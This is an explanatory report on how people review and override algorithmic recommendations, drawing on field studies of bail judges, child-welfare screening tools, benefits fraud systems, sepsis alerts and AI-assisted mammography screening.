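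Asking a doctor about every dismissal would take a lot of time when most alerts are false. A hospital could let nurses dismiss an alert on their own when they will reassess the patient soon and the dismissal will expire by then. It could require a doctor's agreement when the dismissal would cancel an urgent test or treatment, or silence alerts for many hours. If the doctor does not reply within a set time, the alert should stay active and go to another doctor. A nurse who is worried about a patient should be able to call for help without a doctor's agreement even when there is no alert, because the system can miss patients who need help.

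### When a second person decides

Requiring a doctor's agreement is one way to add a second reviewer. The effect depends on whether both reviewers must agree to an override or either can override alone. Suppose both have reviewer A's rates and make their mistakes independently, and the system again produces 500 errors in 10,000 outputs.

| Rule | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
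|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 200 | 95 | 395 |
| Both must agree to override | 80 | 1 | 421 |
| Either can override | 320 | 189 | 369 |

Requiring two people to agree before overriding an output prevents almost all mistaken overrides but also blocks most correct ones. This rule suits cases where a mistaken override would be very harmful, such as dismissing a true sepsis alert. Letting either person override alone suits cases where following a wrong output would be worse than a mistaken override, such as when it would cut off an honest claimant's income.

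These figures assume that the two people judge independently. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment, crews of two made as many errors as people working alone, so putting a second person in the room may do little to reduce errors. The second reviewer should see the evidence without the first reviewer's answer. The two can compare notes afterwards, an exchange that participants in the workshops by Faas and colleagues wanted.

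The first reviewer also should not be the only one who decides when to ask for help. The veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The institution can instead call in the second reviewer automatically whenever the first reviewer and the system disagree, as in the simulation by Berger and colleagues, but it has to budget for the extra reviews.

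### A worked example of an override screen

Suppose a benefits agency uses software that recommends suspending payments when a claimant seems to have earned too much. The agency considers a wrongful suspension worse than a late one, because it can often recover an overpayment but a claimant without income may miss a rent payment. It could specify the review screen as follows.

| Step | Specification |
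|---|---|
| Cases | The queue contains every recommendation to suspend, mixed with a random sample of other claims. |
| Evidence | The official first sees the claim, payslips and bank entries, without the recommendation. Any summary links to the original text. |
| First judgement | The official chooses "continue", "suspend" or "need more information" and marks the most important document. The software saves this answer and does not pass it to the model. |
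| Output | The screen then shows the recommendation, the figures and dates behind it, and the model's known weaknesses. |
| Final decision | "Continue" and "suspend" have buttons of equal size, and neither starts out selected. Each requires one reason from a short list. |
| Time | Managers allow 10 minutes per case and assign no more than 30 a day. The screen has no countdown. |
| Default | The payment continues until officials decide to suspend it. |
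| Authority | One official can continue the payment. A suspension needs a second official, who sees the evidence but not the first official's answer or the recommendation. |
| Changing a decision | Officials can withdraw either decision for the same length of time. |
| Reporting a fault | A separate button sends the case to the team that can stop the software's recommendations. |

Requiring a second official deliberately makes it harder to suspend payments than to continue them. The agency will therefore sometimes keep paying a person who has earned too much, and it should estimate that cost before adopting the rule. Both choices require an equally short reason so that paperwork doesn't influence the decision.

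In a hypothetical case, the software recommends suspending payments to a claimant who received £1,900 in March. The official opens the file, finds a payslip showing that £1,150 of this was holiday pay from a job that has ended, and records "continue". The official then sees the recommendation, with a note that the model often mistakes one-off payments for regular wages. The official keeps the original answer and selects "one-off payment" as the reason, and the claimant is paid as usual. Because this is the fourth such case that week, the official also presses the fault button, and the team starts checking whether the software is making the same mistake with other claimants.

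## Field studies in courts and public agencies

Field studies follow reviewers who make real decisions under real workloads, so they avoid the main weakness of experiments with written cases. But the right answer, which researchers know in most experiments, is harder to establish in the field because a court or agency often learns how a decision turned out only for the people it released, paid or approved.

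### The missing outcomes

Suppose a judge decides whether to release 1,000 defendants before trial. The judge releases 800, and 120 of them miss a court date or are arrested again. Nobody can observe what the other 200 would have done, because they were in jail. If an algorithm recommended releasing 100 of those 200, the judge overrode it in those 100 cases, and the court's records cannot show how many of those overrides were right.

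Researchers can't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which they call the selective labels problem. They can't solve it by assuming that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have jailed them for a reason the score didn't include, such as a threat to a witness. Child-protection agencies have the same problem, because when they take a child into care, they never learn what would have happened at home.

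A study's result can depend on what researchers assume about the missing outcomes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared 62 American bail judges with the algorithm that advised them. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on whether they assumed that all the jailed defendants would have behaved well or that all would have misbehaved. They therefore needed a better way to estimate how those defendants would have behaved.

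### Comparing judges with the algorithm

The data cover 37,855 cases handled by judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation based on them. The software calculated the scores by adding up points for facts such as age and past convictions, not by using a modern machine-learning model. It recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release, for an overall override rate of 18%.

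A judge may override an algorithm because the judge ranks defendants' risk differently, or because the judge agrees with the ranking but prefers to release more defendants. Only the first kind of override shows whether the judge predicts misconduct better or worse than the algorithm, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For example, a judge who released 80% of defendants was compared with a rule that released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

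The researchers used the court's shift system to find out how those people would have behaved. Within a given shift and period, which judge a defendant faced was close to random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar people. The most lenient judges released nearly all defendants whose scores fell below some cut-off, so those judges' records come close to showing how the whole group below that cut-off would behave if released.

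For each such group, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They drew a straight line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave estimated misconduct rates of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those whom the algorithm recommended releasing. They repeated this for other cut-offs to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

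The judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than a lottery that released the same share of defendants at random, but this figure is the least certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

If defendants were released by lottery, about 14.7% of those released would commit misconduct, whatever share was released, because they would be typical defendants. The rate was 15.9% among the defendants the judges actually released. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, so the judges jailed people who were on average safer than those they released. The 9% is very rough, because an error of one percentage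 point in the 14.7% would move it by about six points.

The method depends on how well the straight line predicts what a judge who released everyone would see. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for any behaviour among the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The differences between judges were also fairly stable. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise.

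### What the better judges used

The judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others did. Years of experience made no clear difference, but judges who had been police officers were less likely to beat it.

Both groups also treated the facts behind the risk score in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information that the algorithm ignored. The weaker judges were less likely than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, although both facts did predict misconduct.

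The weaker judges also reacted more strongly to hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money when setting bail, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The better judges were also more likely to order supervision or treatment and less likely to demand money.

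A court might try to teach these habits to its other judges. It could not safely let only the best 10% override, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify that group with confidence.

The study's measure of misconduct combines missed court dates with new arrests. Combining them does not explain the result, because 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. But an arrest depends on what the police notice as well as on what the defendant does. The measure also ignores what detention does to the defendant, so a judge would get no credit for jailing one person instead of another so that a family keeps its only income.

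That omission matters less for bail in this city than elsewhere, because the law there tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A sentencing judge must also consider punishment and deterrence, and may override a risk score for a good reason unrelated to risk. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the "omitted payoff" problem. A benefits agency has a similar problem if it judges its caseworkers only by how much fraud they stop.

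### How a recommendation changes decisions by itself

The judges in that city saw a score and a recommendation together, so their decisions cannot show which of the two influenced them. Kentucky introduced the two at different times. Judges there could already see a defendant's predicted risk level when, in June 2011, the state began recommending that they not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. The calculation of risk stayed the same. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this change as a natural experiment, comparing these cases with high-risk cases, which received no such recommendation.

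Lenient decisions rose by about 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases. Part of that increase came from the new policy's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which Albright estimated they had already been doing in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for this, Albright attributed a 30% to 40% rise in lenient decisions to the recommendation alone in cases close to the line between moderate and high risk.

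Another check used defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. A "low risk" label gives a judge no new information about these defendants, yet the rate of lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could share responsibility for a bad outcome with the people who designed the recommendation. The figures fit this explanation better than the idea that judges had learned something about risk, but the court data don't show what judges feared or whether the extra lenient decisions were right.

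This evidence suggests that when an agency adds a recommendation to a score, its staff will follow the system more closely even if the score has not improved. The agency could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score by showing some reviewers only the score and others both.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a design that avoids many of the assumptions natural experiments need. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores a defendant's risk from age and roughly eight facts about criminal history. The judge had to choose between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return, and received the PSA's scores and recommendation in a random half of cases.

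Randomisation allows a fair comparison, even though it does not reveal what a defendant on cash bail would have done if released. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants, of whom an unknown number would stay out of trouble if released. That number should be about the same in both halves because defendants were assigned by chance. If 600 defendants are released and stay out of trouble without the PSA, and 620 with it, then about 20 fewer people faced an unnecessary demand for bail because of the PSA. The researchers can calculate this difference without knowing how many unnecessary demands remain.

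Across 1,891 cases, the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with its recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when shown it, but made about as many mistakes. The analysis covers roughly 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method, not the trial's final result. One judge made all the decisions they compare, and another judge might have used the scores better or worse.

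Following the PSA every time would have led to more unnecessary bail than leaving the decision to the judge. The judge was the better choice if an unnecessary demand for bail does at least 1.78 times as much harm as a release that ends in a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data were not enough to tell which was better.

This result need not contradict the finding that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their algorithm, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations as they stood, with a stricter cut-off for bail than the judge's. A tool can rank people well and still recommend bail for too many of them. In that case, a court should move the cut-off before telling judges to follow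 the tool more closely or concluding that their overrides are mistakes.

### A review that found little over-reliance

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed this research and earlier work, most of it American, and concluded that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. Most of the tools in use are older statistical scores, so the conclusion may not hold for newer AI. An earlier analysis they cite pooled 22 observational studies and found that courts jailed fewer people after adopting a tool, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

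The review also finds no sign that judges rely too heavily on these tools. Judges override them often, and in Virginia the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time. This is reasonable evidence that judges don't simply copy the score, but weaker evidence against automation bias, because a judge can override many correct recommendations and still accept the wrong ones. In Dane County, the judge disagreed with the PSA in more than a quarter of cases without becoming more accurate. Albright's estimate for Kentucky is also hard to describe as modest.

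A fault in a child-welfare system in Pennsylvania allowed a more direct test of whether reviewers can tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Since 2016, staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm or need agency intervention in the near future. For each report of possible abuse or neglect, a call worker considers the risk score and the caller's account and decides whether to recommend an investigation.

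After the launch, the county discovered that the software had miscalculated some of its inputs in real time, so workers had sometimes seen wrong scores. The county could later calculate the scores the tool should have shown. This gave De-Arteaga and colleagues something close to a test with planted errors, although the errors were accidental and the workers did not know that anyone would check how they handled them.

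Workers followed the wrong scores less often, and they could notice the fault because the county's data system still held each family's correct history. A worker who read that a family had several earlier referrals could doubt a low score without knowing anything about the software. If the fault had also corrupted the records, the worker might have had nothing to compare the score with.

The result shows that some reviewers can resist wrong outputs under ordinary working conditions, but it does not measure how often reviewers detect errors. Many of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, and following a slightly wrong score may still lead to a good decision. "Wrong" here also means different from what the tool should have shown. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor prediction for a particular child, and the result cannot show how often workers notice that.

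The workers also seem to have reduced racial and socioeconomic disparities, which were substantially smaller in their decisions than they would have been under the algorithm alone, according to an abstract of the study on the website The Talking Machines. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They estimated that the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went to investigation was 9 percentage points when workers decided, and would have been 20 points under the algorithm alone. The smaller gap does not prove that the workers made better decisions, because neither figure takes into account which children were in danger.

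### A trial that measured harm to children

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a later trial in another county and measured what happened to the children. They randomly gave child-protection teams access to a similar tool for some of 4,681 referrals. The tool used machine learning to predict whether a child would enter foster care within two years, and showed the result as a score from 1 to 20. Teams of about five people discussed each referral and decided whether to send an investigator. They could ignore the tool, but they looked at it in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available.

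Grimon and Mills avoided much of the missing-outcome problem by using hospital records, which exist whether or not the agency investigates a family. In the group with access to the tool, 21% fewer children went to hospital with injuries. The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, but the teams investigated more of the children who were in danger and fewer of those who were not.

The workers did not just follow the score, and investigations of children with high scores did not increase. Notes from the meetings suggest that the tool saved teams some searching through a family's history and that they spent more of the discussion on what had changed since the last report. The benefits were greatest in complicated cases, including those where workers had written that they were unsure.

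The results on fairness are less certain. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, but these changes were not statistically significant. Teams with the tool investigated fewer Black children with low scores, and the researchers detected no matching rise in harm. But only 4% of the children in the trial were Black, so the researchers could have missed a rise.

Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This comparison was not randomised, because the agency could not legally let the algorithm decide. Hospital records may also miss neglect that never leads to an injury. The trial is part of a research programme led partly by Rhema Vaithianathan, whose centre developed the tool, so a replication by an unconnected group would be useful.

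These teams gained more from their tool than the bail judges did, plausibly because they knew about the new allegation, which the algorithm did not use, and talked it over with colleagues. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided alone from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The trial did not vary these conditions, so it cannot show which of them mattered. An agency that copies the software without the meeting therefore cannot assume it will get the same result.

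### What acceptance rates can show

Most agencies have no evidence comparable to a randomised trial, but they can usually report how often staff accept the system's output. In 2014, job centres in Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. A computer calculated each profile by applying fixed rules to questionnaire answers, without machine learning. The Polish digital rights group Panoptykon reported that staff changed fewer than one profile in 100. The group suggested that staff lacked time, feared their managers' reaction or thought the computer was more objective.

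In Spain, police use VioGén, a statistical score based on a police questionnaire, to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. The estimate affects how much protection she receives. Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the system's risk level in about 95% of cases. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, so they could correct only scores that were too low.

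Neither rate shows whether reviewers were right to accept the outputs, because even careful reviewers rarely override an accurate system. The same caution applies to Sweden's employment service, which gives caseworkers a statistical assessment of a jobseeker's chances of finding work.

An acceptance rate limits the share of errors that staff can have corrected. If 10% of the Polish profiles were wrong and staff changed fewer than 1% of all profiles, they corrected fewer than a tenth of the errors, even if every change was right. At the same error rate, Spanish officers who changed 5% of outputs could have corrected at most half. If an agency has an independent estimate of its system's error rate and this maximum is very low, it can tell that review is failing without examining individual overrides.

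A high override rate is much less informative than a low one about how many errors people correct. The bail judges overrode 18% of recommendations, enough to correct many errors, but most of them still did worse than the algorithm.

### Michigan's fraud findings

An agency can estimate its error rate more closely by reviewing old decisions. Michigan had to do this after introducing the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to find fraud in unemployment benefits. MiDAS used fixed rules, not machine learning, to look for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. Like Australia's Robodebt scheme, it could create a discrepancy by spreading a person's earnings evenly over weeks when they had not worked.

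The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer in time, the system could issue a finding of fraud without anyone looking at the case. The claimant had to repay the money and could owe a penalty of four times the amount.

In 2017, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency released its review of 62,784 fraud findings. The computer had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had taken some part in the other 22,589, of which 44% were wrong.

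The staff may not account for the whole difference between 85% and 44%, because they may have received different kinds of cases. The 44% figure is still alarming, because it means about 9,900 findings of fraud were wrong even though staff were involved. The figures don't show what the staff did in each case, how long they had or whether they could see that the earnings had been averaged.

The agency said that it had stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and had refunded about $21 million. Claimants argued that refunds were not enough, because the state had seized wages and tax refunds without giving them a fair chance to respond. The state replied that they could not sue it for damages under Michigan's constitution. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

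### The Medicare pilot

A newer American programme requires a person to approve each refusal. In January 2026 Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI and other software to check whether certain treatments, including skin substitutes for wounds and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis, meet Medicare's existing rules. A doctor or hospital can ask for approval before the treatment, or go ahead and have the claim checked before payment.

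The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) says that its pilot will protect patients from needless procedures and taxpayers from waste. It says that a licensed clinician, not the software, must make the final decision on a refusal. The rules on what Medicare covers have not changed.

Critics, including members of Congress and doctors' groups, object to how CMS pays the companies. Each company receives a share of the spending it averts, so it earns more when it refuses more. CMS answers that it also adjusts the payments for the quality of the companies' work. But the clinicians who check the refusals work for these companies, and a clinician who often overrules the software reduces the company's income. None of the bail judges or hotline workers had an employer with that incentive.

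The clinician's signature on every refusal would not by itself show how many wrong refusals clinicians catch. Some doctors will challenge a refusal, but others will choose a different treatment or give up, and nobody will learn whether the patient would have benefited. CMS could find out more by having clinicians with no connection to the company review a random sample of refusals, without being told what the software or the first clinician had decided. The sample would also need to include approvals, because a company that feared losing its contract might start to approve treatments that do not meet the rules.

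## Field studies in hospitals

Hospitals can often learn what happened after a reviewer rejected an output, whereas courts can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. If a doctor dismisses a sepsis alert, the patient stays on the ward, and later tests may show whether the alert was right. Treatment can make this harder to determine, because a patient who gets antibiotics early may never develop the signs that would have confirmed sepsis.

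Logs of what staff did with real AI outputs are the evidence closest to daily practice. Trials in routine care are nearly as close and add a fair comparison group. Simulations with practising clinicians are further from daily work, but researchers can plant errors in them and so know which outputs are wrong.

### Medication alerts

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software may alert them to an allergy, an interaction with another drug or an excessive dose. These alerts generally come from fixed rules, not machine learning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of how clinicians responded to such alerts in real prescribing. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, depending on the study. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient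 had tolerated the drug before.

In most of the studies, experts compared overrides with patients' records and published guidelines. They judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, and the share varied widely even for the same type of alert.

| Alert about | Share overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46%–95% | 63.4%–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3%–95.6% | 0%–95% |
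| Dose | 82%–96.8% | 43.9%–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4%–97.1% | 27%–87.5% |
| Risks for older patients | 2%–87.1% | 14.3%–57% |

Some of this variation probably comes from the experts, because each research team wrote its own criteria. Experts within a team agreed closely, but different teams might not have agreed with each other. All five studies that looked for drug-related harm to patients reported more of it after inappropriate overrides.

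*Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts about kidney function over three years. Experts judged only 85 of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. The 40 prescribers who received more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% for the others. That pattern fits alert fatigue, but these prescribers may also have had more patients with long-standing kidney disease, who trigger the same alert repeatedly.

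These reviews show how often clinicians were right to reject an alert, but finding the detection rate also requires checking the alerts they accepted.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* examined 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode. It reviewed the records for 200 overridden alerts and 182 that physicians had not overridden, and found only 28 of the 382 clinically relevant. Even if all 28 were among the 182 that physicians had not overridden, the other 154 were irrelevant. The study deliberately chose these drugs for their high override rates, so the figures do not describe the whole system. They do show that a physician who accepts an alert has not necessarily found it useful.

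### When ignoring a sepsis alert is reasonable

Clinicians who override most alerts look less careless when the alerts carry little information. The best-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, whose alerts the University of Michigan paused in 2020. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared its scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, meaning it scored a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

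According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. It therefore raised alerts in about 6,900 stays, of which about 840, or 12%, involved sepsis. For a nurse, an alert meant a 12% chance of sepsis, compared with about 7% across all stays.

The model also added little to what doctors already knew. It identified "only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician", according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

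Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, investigated why the model could look much better in some tests than in others. They used records of 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and varied the cut-off after which they no longer counted the model's predictions. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which could mean that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

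| Predictions counted | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Patients with sepsis who were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first such order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model's alerts seem to have depended heavily on signs that clinicians were already treating the patient. Among patients flagged before those signs appeared, 5% had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients. An alert at that stage therefore gave a nurse no more reason to check that patient than any other. The serious harm that can follow from missing sepsis does not change this, because it applies equally to patients without an alert.

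These figures are limited because doctors order blood tests and fluids for many reasons, so an order does not prove that anyone suspected sepsis, and because the model had less data early in a stay. But timing still matters when staff are judged by their response to alerts, because a correct alert may need no response if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this as much to alert fatigue and workload as to the model. A similar share of alerts was correct at Michigan, but nothing suggests that the alerts staff acknowledged were the correct ones. A log of unacknowledged alerts doesn't show whether a nurse considered an alert and rejected it or never read it.

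The same software can also deserve more trust in one hospital than in another. In a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, the Epic sepsis model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. A cancer hospital could therefore have good reason to override more alerts than a small general hospital using the same product.

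### Sepsis alerts that clinicians answered

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports on logs from five hospitals that used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning tool from Johns Hopkins University that warns of sepsis. The tool raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters. Clinicians recorded an assessment for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed.

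TREWS raised alerts in about 7% of encounters and caught 82% of sepsis cases, while the Epic model at Michigan raised them in 18% of stays and caught 33%. The comparison is rough because the patients and the definitions of sepsis differed, but alert fatigue may explain part of the difference in how staff responded. At one hospital, clinicians' feedback led the developers to delay each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ trouble. This probably made the alerts more convincing but gave staff less warning.

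The Johns Hopkins researchers also used patients' records to work out afterwards who had had sepsis. Clinicians had rejected about 29% of the assessed alerts for those patients. The study's counts imply that they also rejected about three-quarters of the alerts for patients without sepsis.

Few figures from routine care come this close to a detection rate and a false override rate. But some patients may have developed sepsis only after the clinician's assessment, and the later sepsis label may partly reflect which tests and treatments the clinician chose. The only TREWS errors the figures cover are wrong alerts, not patients with sepsis for whom it raised no alert.

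TREWS monitored 590,736 patients, and the researchers focused on 6,877 with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics, Physician's Weekly reported. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they did not, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*.

The study was observational, so the quick response may not explain the whole difference. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss true alerts in complex or unusual cases, and those patients may have been more likely to die anyway. Wards with enough staff to answer alerts quickly may also provide other care quickly. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study cannot show how many would have died without TREWS.

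A randomised trial in routine practice avoids these problems. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes one that compared a machine-learning sepsis alert with standard care in an emergency department in Thailand. About 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour with the alert, and about 60% without it. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but it does not show whether doctors rejected the false alarms, some of which may have led to needless antibiotics.

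Nurses and intensive-care doctors helped to develop TREWS from the start. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* considers this a major factor in the system's success. But it also points out that TREWS and the Epic model differ in their training data, in what they predict and in how much support hospitals gave them, so the contrast between them has no single explanation.

### More cancers found with AI in Sweden

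Some of the strongest evidence that hospitals can do better with AI comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In MASAI, a randomised trial within the Swedish programme, AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

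*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers not found at screening but diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard reading, or roughly 82 and 93 cancers.

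The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed, as intended, that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear.

These results show that radiologists working with the AI did better than two radiologists working without it, but they do not show that the radiologists caught the AI's errors. The same overall detection rate is possible whether or not they did. Suppose the AI marks 80 of 100 cancers, and the radiologists accept every mark and find nothing else. They find 80% of the cancers without correcting any of the AI's misses. If the AI instead marks only 60, and the radiologists accept 55 of those and find 25 of the 40 it missed, they also find 80%.

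The difference between the two teams of radiologists becomes important if the AI gets worse, for example after the clinic buys a new X-ray machine. The second team would still find many of the cancers that the AI missed, while the first would find none. Until then, a screening programme may care only about the total.

### Cancers that the AI tagged as normal

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) shows in more detail what radiologists did with the AI's outputs. It followed 461,818 women in routine screening at 12 sites in Germany. Two radiologists read each examination independently. If either found it suspicious, the case went to a consensus meeting, which decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

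Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use software from the company Vara, so the study was not randomised. The AI group contained every examination for which at least one of the two radiologists used the software. After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, with about the same recall rate. Vara also took part in the research.

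In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as "normal", meaning it was confident that they showed no cancer. Radiologists sent 8,032 of them to the consensus meeting anyway, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 diagnoses of cancers that the software had missed in live use.

The share of the AI's missed cancers that the radiologists caught was still unknown, because nobody yet knew how many cancers both had missed. The 20 they caught would be half of the AI's misses if 20 more came to light later, or a quarter if 60 more did.

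The control group provides a clue about automation bias. The AI also scored the control group's examinations, but the radiologists didn't see the results. They found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that the AI would have tagged as normal. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers among the examinations tagged as normal, instead of 20.

The tag may have made the radiologists less watchful, but simple inattention would not explain why they sent about the same share of these examinations to the consensus meeting as the control group did (5.2% and 5.1%) and recalled slightly more of the women. The numbers are small, and radiologists chose when to use the software, so the gap may also come from chance or from differences between the women.

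Radiologists with the software spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on one without a tag or warning. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what the results would have been if nobody had read the "normal" examinations. Compared with the control group, the detection rate would have been 16.7% higher (it was 17.6% higher when radiologists read every examination), and the recall rate would have been 15% lower.

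Human review of these examinations therefore found only 20 cancers and caused many unnecessary recalls. There were about 95 recalls for each cancer found, compared with about seven in the AI group as a whole. A programme could reasonably decide that finding 20 cancers is worth the extra recalls and reading time, but it would have to weigh them against what the same radiologists could find elsewhere.

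*How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* examines stored images from Norway of 24 cancers that screening had found but an AI had scored at 7 or below out of 10. On review, radiologists considered five of the cancers visible enough to count as errors by the AI.

A software update can change how many such cases are left for people to catch. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that an older version gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers that screening had found, while a newer one gave it to 93.5%, halving the share with a lower score. Neither study tested how radiologists respond to the scores, so the results show only how many cases are left for radiologists to catch.

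### Warnings that radiologists rejected

The German software also had a "safety net" for examinations it classified as highly suspicious. It showed no result while the radiologist first read the images, so it could not influence that reading. If the radiologist judged them normal, the software showed a warning and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion.

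The warning appeared for 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that the 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. That may overstate the benefit, because the other radiologist might have noticed some of these cancers.

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings. Each rejection could have spared a healthy woman further tests or missed a cancer. If just one in 50 of the rejected warnings was correct, the radiologists dismissed about 23 cancers. The researchers did not yet know what happened to these women and planned to follow them for two to three years to find out.

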